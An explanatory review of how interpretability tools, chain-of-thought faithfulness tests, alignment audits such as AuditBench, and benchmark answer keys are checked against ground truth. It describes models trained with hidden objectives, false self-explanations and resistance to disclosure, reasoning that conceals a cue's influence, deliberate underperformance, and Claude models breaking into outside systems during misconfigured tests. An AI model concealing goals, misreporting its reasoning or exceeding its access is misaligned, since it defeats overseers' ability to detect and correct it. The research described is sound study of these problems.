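Researchers have since applied the same check to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for explaining language models. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ Σ *zⱼ dⱼ*

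Here *x* is the list of activations, *dⱼ* is an entry in the dictionary, and *zⱼ* is how strongly that entry is active, which is zero for most entries. The entries are called features, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a concept the model uses. A language model names a feature by reading passages in which the feature is active and writing a description, such as "legal terminology". A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

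Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and on copies of them with random weights. For the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well on these metrics as features from the trained model. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that replaced each word with fresh random noise. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained ones.

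A network with random weights can have features with accurate descriptions because its input has structure. The network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can pick the word out, and "occurrences of this word" is a true description. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as features for more abstract concepts would. So the autoencoders probably found something extra in the trained models, but the interpretability score didn't measure it.

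Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial activations to find out whether autoencoders recover the right features. They generated lists of 100 numbers by adding together, on average, 20 features from a set of 3,200 that they had chosen at random. They then trained four types of autoencoder on the lists and measured how well each one could reproduce them, using the explained variance:

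1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance from the mean)

When every feature was equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is right. Heap and colleagues, using an easier artificial test, found settings at which autoencoders recovered nearly all the true features, so the result depends heavily on how hard the test is.

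Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so for these models Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random versions. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary entries.

| Version | Explained variance | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
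| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of autoencoder. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

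That conclusion is sound, but the paper's claim that random baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong. The close matches come mostly from the version whose decoder stays near its random start, and this version still learns a lot. Each decoder entry must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6 of the entry's length (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The encoder can also learn when each feature should be active, and the interpretability score depends on that. It is therefore not surprising that this version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. With the encoder fixed at random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

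### Networks built to work in a known way

To check whether an explanation is correct, researchers need a network whose workings they know in detail, because a random network shows only what an explanation should not look like. One way to get such a network is to write it as a program.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One of the programs calculates, at each position in a sequence, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the right output is 1, ½, ⅓, ½. In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and a later layer averages the marks up to each position. Those two components are the network's circuit, the parts that carry out the task, so an interpretability tool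 that picks out different components is wrong.

Explanations are easy to score on compiled networks, but these networks are very different from trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, and it keeps each variable in a separate space, whereas trained networks seem to use the same numbers to represent many concepts. A tool could do well on compiled networks and fail on trained ones, or the reverse.

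Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to combine a known circuit with realistic weights in one network. They trained ordinary transformers to follow the compiled programs internally. During training, they ran a network on two inputs and copied the activity of one component from the second run into the first. If the component was supposed to mark each "x", the output had to match what the program would give for the first input with the second input's marks. They also copied the activity of components outside the intended circuit, and trained the network until this made no difference to its output. Without this step, components outside the circuit also affected the output, so the intended circuit would have been the wrong standard for testing explanations.

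The researchers used 16 of the collection's 86 networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. The best known, ACDC, removes connections and checks whether the output changes. It clearly beat a method called subnetwork probing. A randomly chosen ACDC result was better than a randomly chosen result from subnetwork probing about 74% of the time, and a gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons had found no significant difference between the two, but they relied mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, which reflect expert opinion. ACDC was about as good as one newer method, a form of edge attribution patching.

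Gupta and colleagues checked how closely their networks resemble normally trained ones. The weights had a similar distribution, and when the parts that ACDC rejected were removed, accuracy changed more like it does in normally trained networks than it did in compiled networks. But the unusual training also left the networks with very small gradients, which the researchers suspect is why two gradient-based methods did badly. The ranking may therefore depend partly on how the networks were built. Setting the activity of some components outside the circuits to zero also changed the output, which could mean that the circuits are not exactly as intended, although many researchers distrust that kind of intervention.

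Each of these networks is very small and runs only one algorithm. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in such simple networks won't give faithful results on a large model. The networks' small gradients cast doubt on this, because they could make a method fail for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models.

### Models trained to explain themselves falsely

More recent tests plant rules in larger language models. A tool can appear to work in these tests when the model would have explained its rule if asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled what the model said about itself. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, each copy following its own rule based on one to four of them. Some copies learned to give the true rule as their reason, some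 learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false rule that used none of the same information.

In one example, the true rule depends on whether oversight is low, logging is off and risk is high. The false explanation refers to an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score. A reader would find either explanation believable if they saw it alone.

To score a tool, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the tool's output and ten of a copy's decisions, and had it work out the copy's rule. Another model then used that rule to predict the copy's decisions in 90 new cases. When the copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points over the ten decisions alone. Sparse autoencoders and two other methods that read the model's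 internal activity gave no reliable benefit.

The gradient is the oldest of these methods and passed the randomisation test in 2018. It was again among the more useful, though the gain was small. This may be because, in Zhong and colleagues' analysis, gradient scores mostly reflected which information affected the decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflected what information was in the input. The autoencoders may also have been at a disadvantage because they were ready-made ones for Gemma and might have had no features for the newly trained rules.

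Zhong and colleagues don't claim that language models normally follow simple decision rules, and they accept that their test gives up some realism for control. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how well interpretability methods work on a model built for such tests depends strongly on how its builders trained it, so a tool's score may reflect the training as much as the tool. The same problem could affect tests of whether interpretability tools help auditors find hidden behaviours.

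Unlike a compiled program, a trained network may not have one correct description. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, it is still an open question whether explanations of a network's internal mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

### Cues that change a model's answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is the easiest explanation to read, and researchers can test it without looking inside the model. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue is very probably the reason, because nothing else has changed. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

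Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was an answer attributed to an expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), such cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that when a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader could easily have thought it more thorough.

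Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of cue. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure in the earlier study. Young thinks this is probably because the new cues were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may also have changed.

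Checking whether a model switched its answer is mechanical, but deciding whether its reasoning acknowledges the cue takes judgement. Young's second method counted any text containing certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three model judges. It gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 82.6%, and the two methods disagreed far more about some cues than others.

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
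|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for the professor probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor but doesn't give the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. Sonnet was told to count only reasoning that depended on the cue. The method also changes how the models rank: Qwen3.5-27B comes first with key phrases and the panel but seventh with Sonnet. Young had no cases labelled by people, so there is no way to tell which method was closer to the truth.

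A user who sees only a model's final answer, and not its reasoning, would usually not know that a cue had influenced it. A simple keyword search found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

In the newest replication, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested whether models can follow a cue that takes some work to use without mentioning it in their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues had argued in 2025 that a model that can't decode a cue without writing out the steps will leave visible traces in its reasoning when it follows the cue, but they had tested only Google's Gemini models. The new study covered 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple cue was a wrong answer in a tag next to the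 question, and the complex cue was a rule that the model had to work through to find the wrong answer. Each model got 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly, because a model may accept a cue more readily when it doesn't know the answer. When the researchers dropped this requirement for one model, it followed the complex cue about twice as often.

They measured hidden influence as

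Δ = (share of questions where the model follows the cue without mentioning it) − (share where it picks the same wrong option with no cue)

For the simple cue, Δ ranged from 0.03 for two models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For the complex cue, it was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the complex cue often, but almost always reported doing so. Two models had a Δ of about 0.05, or only three questions out of 60. The largest complex-cue value, 0.17 for Qwen3.5-122B, came from a different kind of cue, so it isn't directly comparable.

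This is good news for people who monitor models by reading their reasoning, but it doesn't fully establish Emmons and colleagues' explanation. A model may ignore a complex cue because it can't decode it, or because working through the rule makes it less willing to accept the answer, and the experiment can't separate the two. In further tests, Dhoot and colleagues found that models often mentioned cues that they could have decoded silently. If models do this out of habit rather than necessity, further training could stop it. Models also differ in what they can do silently. Writing out the reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.5's accuracy on multi-digit multiplication but barely improved Claude Opus 4.8's, so we can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

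*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether its models' reasoning is faithful. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they use different methods.

### Whether an unmentioned cue makes an explanation false

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue. A cue might draw a model's attention to an option, and the model might then find an argument for it and base its answer on that argument. The explanation would then be incomplete but not made up, because the written steps did lead to the answer. A model may also mention a cue while checking its answer even though the cue had no effect, so either the presence or the absence of a mention can mislead.

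Researchers can test a model's written reasoning separately by cutting it short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning says, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. Young reports that when Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

Neither test can replace the other. Someone checking an argument needs to know whether its steps support the answer. But an explanation of why the model gave a different answer yesterday has to mention the cue, even if every step it lists was real, because the answer would not have changed without the cue.

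Training may affect how often this happens. Dhoot and colleagues tested a public model, OLMo 3, at several stages of its training. After the model had learned from example answers, it followed simple cues most often but was also most open about it. It would often work out the correct answer, notice that the planted one was different, and write that it was giving in. After further training on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, it followed cues less often. But when it did, it was more likely to rework its argument to reach the planted answer and present the result as its own. Anyone reading that reasoning would see only a mistaken argument, with no sign that a planted answer lay behind it. Later reinforcement learning did not make the model noticeably more open. The study tested one family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

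## Alignment audits tested on models with planted behaviours

In an alignment audit, auditors look for unwanted behaviour that a model does not disclose, such as favouring one country's interests or faking test results. Unlike researchers testing an explanation, who start with behaviour they have seen and ask whether the stated cause is the real one, auditors don't know whether there is anything to find. If they find nothing, they can't tell from the audit whether the model is sound or they missed something.

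Researchers measure how often auditors miss things by training a behaviour into a model and having auditors search for it without knowing what it is. They then compare the auditors' findings with the behaviour they planted. Researchers used a similar method when they planted wrong marks among an AI system's scores for teaching videos. A planted behaviour is harder to find because it may appear only in certain conversations, and the auditor has to think of starting one.

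Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind game of this kind with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This showed that an audit can work, but four teams are too few to estimate how often. Even if they were a random sample of auditors, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. The same people also couldn't play again once they had learned the answer. Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues tested the same model with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like.

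### How AuditBench works

AuditBench, released in February 2026, extends this approach to 56 models and 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained each copy to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one hidden behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, are obvious in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally, and a third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the results the tests expect.

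The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies on conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it in PRISM-4. They also trained every model not to admit to the behaviour, at one of two levels of resistance. This gives four versions of each behaviour, and 56 models in total.

The answer key is correct only if the models learned the planted behaviours, so the researchers tested each model on 50 scenarios written to bring out its behaviour, and a model judge scored the replies. Each of the 56 models showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

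The investigator is an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the model under audit, and in most set-ups it has one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it must name ten possible hidden behaviours. The audit succeeds if a model judge rates any of the ten as a match for the planted one. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 set-ups, or 896 audits per set-up and 11,648 in all.

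These rules are generous in some ways, because the agent knows there is a planted behaviour and can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. If it gave the same ten guesses every time and they happened to cover three of the 14 behaviours, it would score 21% without sending any messages. Because every model has a planted behaviour, the test also can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a problem in a sound model. The rules are harsh in one way, since an agent that discovers a real flaw left over from the original Llama gets no credit for it.

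### What the investigator found

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling of user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three techniques, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an existing auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
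| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three techniques at the top can draw out behaviour that ordinary chat might not. In text completion, the investigator supplies the start of a document, without chat formatting, and the model continues it. In user-message sampling, the model writes what a user might say next. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. All three are black-box tools, meaning that they use only the model's input and output text.

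Without a second model to help, these three techniques made no measurable difference, and the gap between them and ordinary chat was fewer than ten audits out of 896. When a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the results at once, they became the three best tools in the test.

White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activity, did worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, as Zhong and colleagues also found with their much smaller models. Activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words, were among the best of these tools and beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. The worst tool of any kind, also a white-box one, adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations and shows the investigator the altered reply beside the normal one.

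Some tools changed which behaviours the investigator found without increasing the total. Petri is an agent that turns short instructions into long test conversations. Before the audits, the researchers ran it on every model with 106 standard instructions, then let the investigator read the 50 most worrying transcripts or their summaries. With Petri, the investigator identified the behaviour in 41 of 64 audits of models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 by ordinary chat. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in only 37 of 64 audits, down from 60. Its overall rate was 30.9% with Petri and 35.5% with ordinary chat, so an auditor who compared only these rates would discard a tool that more than doubled detection of one serious fault.

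### Good evidence that did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues' central finding is that a tool can produce accurate clues about a hidden behaviour and still not help an investigator identify it. They call this a tool-to-agent gap.

The way people develop such tools makes this easy to miss. Running thousands of full audits for every small design change would be impractical, so the researchers instead ran each tool on 12 of the models and had a judge decide whether the output was informative about the true behaviour. But the judge already knew the behaviour, which an investigator has to discover. For example, the autoencoder's output for the model that fakes programming solutions included a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This is an excellent clue to anyone who knows what was planted. The investigators saw it, asked general questions about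 puzzles and coding, and failed to identify the faked test results.

Investigators also misread plain text. Petri's summaries of one model described its enthusiasm growing as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour. The investigators mistook this for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and gave the wrong answer.

In other cases the investigator made little use of its tools. It never called the text-completion tool in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Text completion reliably brought out some behaviours when a helper wrote the prompts, but without the helper the investigator succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of audits. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

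A tool can also mislead investigators. Those who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which none of the 14 behaviours involves very directly. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, so their confessions were unreliable evidence.

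Some tools also had clear successes. With ordinary chat, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. With the autoencoder, it saw features about regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the tools with a helper each raised it to 15. This example favours the tools, though, because the model was one of the 12 on which the researchers had developed them. The model that favours Anthropic's researchers was not among those 12, and no white-box tool helped with it. When the investigator had this model write user messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

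Part of the gap may be specific to Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model of late 2026. A better investigator might call its tools more often and draw better conclusions from them, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. It still wouldn't be safe to judge a tool by its output alone, because human auditors also follow false leads. The only way to learn whether a tool helps them is to compare how many audits succeed with and without it.

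### How the planting changes the result

An audit that finds 58% of planted behaviours would not necessarily find 58% of real ones. Within AuditBench, results vary widely even between models with the same behaviours. Averaged across the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and trained the model less strongly to resist disclosure. The rate was 22.2% when the researchers had planted it with conversations and trained the model more strongly. On that harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

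The problem is clearest with the best tool, text completion with a helper, which succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0% and the four groups are equal in size, so it must have averaged about 31% on the two conversation-trained groups. This is probably because a model trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4's flaw tends to produce similar reports when asked to continue a document. Text completion is therefore a good way to recover training text, but a fault that developers don't know about wouldn't normally be described 40,000 times in a model's training data.

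In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined what else changes when researchers plant a behaviour. A model organism is a model trained to have a known fault so that others can study it. Its makers usually check that the fault is present and little else. Wang and colleagues argue that makers should also check whether the model has kept its general knowledge, its ability to hold a conversation, and a natural way of writing out its reasoning.

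Wang and colleagues first re-examined the yes-or-no decision models that Zhong and colleagues had built to test explanations. In a sample of 80 that had learned no explanation, conversation quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and the naturalness of the reasoning was 46.7%. When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no reasons because it had learned to reply with a single word. An auditor would learn nothing by questioning it, but only because the training had damaged it. They then trained new models on the same hidden rules with a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, and this recovered much of the lost ability.

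They reran nine interpretability tools on both versions. One of these, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Its accuracy improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, it also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

Wang and colleagues also built medical models with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment because the patient is young, or giving a low dose because the patient is Asian. To keep the rest of each model intact, they averaged its weights with those of the original:

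*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *q W*₁

Here *W*₀ is the original model, *W*₁ is the fully biased one, and *q* sets the mix. For one model with the age bias, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 did not weaken the bias, which appeared in 72% to 76% of the relevant questions. Lowering *q* further brought medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning closer to the original model's, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too weak to count as planted. Two models can therefore show a fault equally often but differ considerably in other ways.

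An AI auditor then searched 163 of these models, three times each in every set-up. It started with ten examples of biased answers, and a model judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. The auditor did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. White-box tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty made the results for age worse. Without white-box tools, the auditor's score depended most on how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). Much of the auditor's success thus came from models whose reasoning revealed the bias, and this kind of evidence is the most likely to be missing in a model that conceals something.

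Wang and colleagues conclude that their quality checks predict how much an audit will reveal, but the evidence is mixed. A white-box tool tended to reveal more about race-biased models with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about gender-biased models with better conversation (−0.40). An auditor who doesn't yet know the fault therefore could not tell which way to correct for quality. The 163 models are also variations on three biases, and the researchers note that the links are only correlations. Nobody knows whether a model with a naturally acquired fault would resemble its healthy original as closely as these checks require. Still, the study gives good reason not to trust a ranking of audit tools based on one way of planting behaviours.

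AuditBench results probably overstate how well audits work. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this sort of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a fault that arose on its own over a long training run might be more widely spread and harder to find.

### What a clean audit is worth

The detection rate determines how reassuring it is when an audit finds nothing. If *p* is the chance beforehand that a model has a hidden fault, *d* is the share of such faults that the audit detects, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then the chance that a model with a clean audit has a fault is

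*P* = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose that one model in five has a hidden fault. If an audit detects 86.6% of faults (the best result for any group in AuditBench), a clean result lowers the chance that the model has a fault from 20% to about 3%. If it detects 58.0%, the chance falls to about 10%. At 22.2%, the average for the hardest group, it falls only to about 16%. Nobody knows which of these detection rates, if any, applies to a newly trained commercial model.

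Repeating the audit is of limited help when there is no answer key. An investigator that succeeds in 1 of 16 attempts will probably name the fault at least once in a few dozen attempts. But each attempt yields ten guesses, so someone would still have to pick the correct one out from several hundred wrong ones.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of this outside a benchmark. It describes cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access,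 which Anthropic came across in August only because it was assembling material to share with METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The four incidents serve as a small answer key, but finding all four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47% at 95% confidence. Even that figure assumes the four are typical of the incidents there are to find, but they all came from tests by the same partner, and Anthropic's earlier scans had already found each of them.

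### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have no ground truth for the most important question, whether their models have dangerous goals that nobody has noticed, so they make an argument and ask experts to judge it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. The previous report had called it "very low", according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument rests partly on the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. It says each of these suggests that unnoticed misalignment of this kind is "unlikely" or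 "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion is stronger than any single piece of evidence for it. Four independent pieces of evidence can justify that. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and the assessment of current models depends on much the same ability. If the audits all miss the same kind of misalignment, these pieces of evidence would be unreliable for the same reason.

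METR published a review of this part of the report in October. In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised the outcome in a heading as METR questioning the method but affirming that risk is low. It is easy to read too much into that affirmation. Because the reviewers doubted that the methods would have found a problem, they couldn't take much reassurance from the lack of one in the results, and they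 agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also drew on other internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. The 2026 reviewers could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence and point to gaps. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But they could not establish from a report whether the models were misaligned, or how many faults Anthropic's audits miss.

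Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording and details during the process but none of its conclusions. This is reassuring about this review but less so about such reviews in general, since the public might never hear of one that a developer had blocked. METR expects different terms in future, after an announcement by Anthropic about access for independent evaluators.

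A reviewer's error rate can be measured when someone else has the answers, as with the clinicians and teachers who checked AI output. Nobody can calculate METR's error rate here. As a substitute, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, proposes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view and see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra argues that this is needed because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and because companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Readers could then spot weak reasoning, though not an error they all make, and companies' need to protect trade secrets limits how much anyone can publish.

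The capabilities part of METR's judgement probably has the firmest basis, because evaluators can test what a model can do against known answers. But those tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in another auditing game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The first limitation Anthropic lists in its own argument is that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

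## When the answer key is wrong

AuditBench could rely on its answer key because it planted every behaviour in the key and then checked that each one appeared. Few answer keys are as reliable. The key for a benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models, usually comes from people who write or label the questions, or from software tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. When a model's answer differs from such a key, the model may be right.

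Some labels are wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about statistics, tested models on several exams written for students. The researchers rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found that 2 of the 25 official answers in a high-school exam were wrong. One gave two sampling methods in the wrong order.

Other questions have several defensible answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, includes physics problems about imaginary universes. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), the rules in three of these problems are too loose to determine a single answer, so a model can lose the mark just by interpreting them differently from the question's author.

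In programming, hidden tests may depend on details missing from the task description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a task about a program that draws diagrams of other programs. The diagrams were supposed to show what type of data each item holds. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the task description, so a solution that drew the diagrams correctly but used another name would fail.

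Tests can also check too little. If the test of a password-reset feature checks only that the user receives an email, a program can pass even though the new password doesn't work. (A test that confirms the program did the task but omits other qualities users need is a separate problem.) Weak tests raise scores, whereas the other faults usually lower them.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 100 of them. A perfect system matches the other 900 labels and scores 90%. A system can score higher only by repeating some of the key's mistakes.

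Of two good systems, system A might be right more often, but system B might have learned from a textbook that shares many of the answer key's mistakes.

| Invented data | Perfect system | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with the 900 correct labels | 900 | 873 | 855 |
| Matches with the 100 wrong labels | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| **Score on the benchmark** | 90.0% | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| **Answers that are really right** | 100% | 97.0% | 91.3% |

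System B appears to be about two points better than A, although it is really almost six points worse, and it comes within half a point of the perfect system. In general, if *w* is the share of wrong labels, *a* the system's accuracy on correctly labelled questions and *m* the share of wrong labels that it matches, the score is

*S* = (1 − *w*)*a* + *wm*

If 10% of the key's labels are wrong, the errors fall at random, and neither system ever matches a wrong label, both scores shrink by about 10% and the better system stays ahead. The order can reverse if one system gives the same wrong answers as the key, or if the errors are concentrated in the better system's strongest subject.

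Wrong labels also distort calibration. If the perfect system stated 100% confidence in every answer, it would look overconfident by ten points.

### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source software project and asks it to fix the code. Tests that the model doesn't see, mostly written by the programmers who made the original fix, then check its work. Many of these tests turned out to reject correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as a new version called SWE-bench Verified.

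That review missed many faults. By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details of the solution that the description didn't give. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. One of these tasks came from a fix for three problems in a mathematical function, and its tests covered all three although its description covered only one.

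The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, which were chosen because a model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models would already have been close to it.

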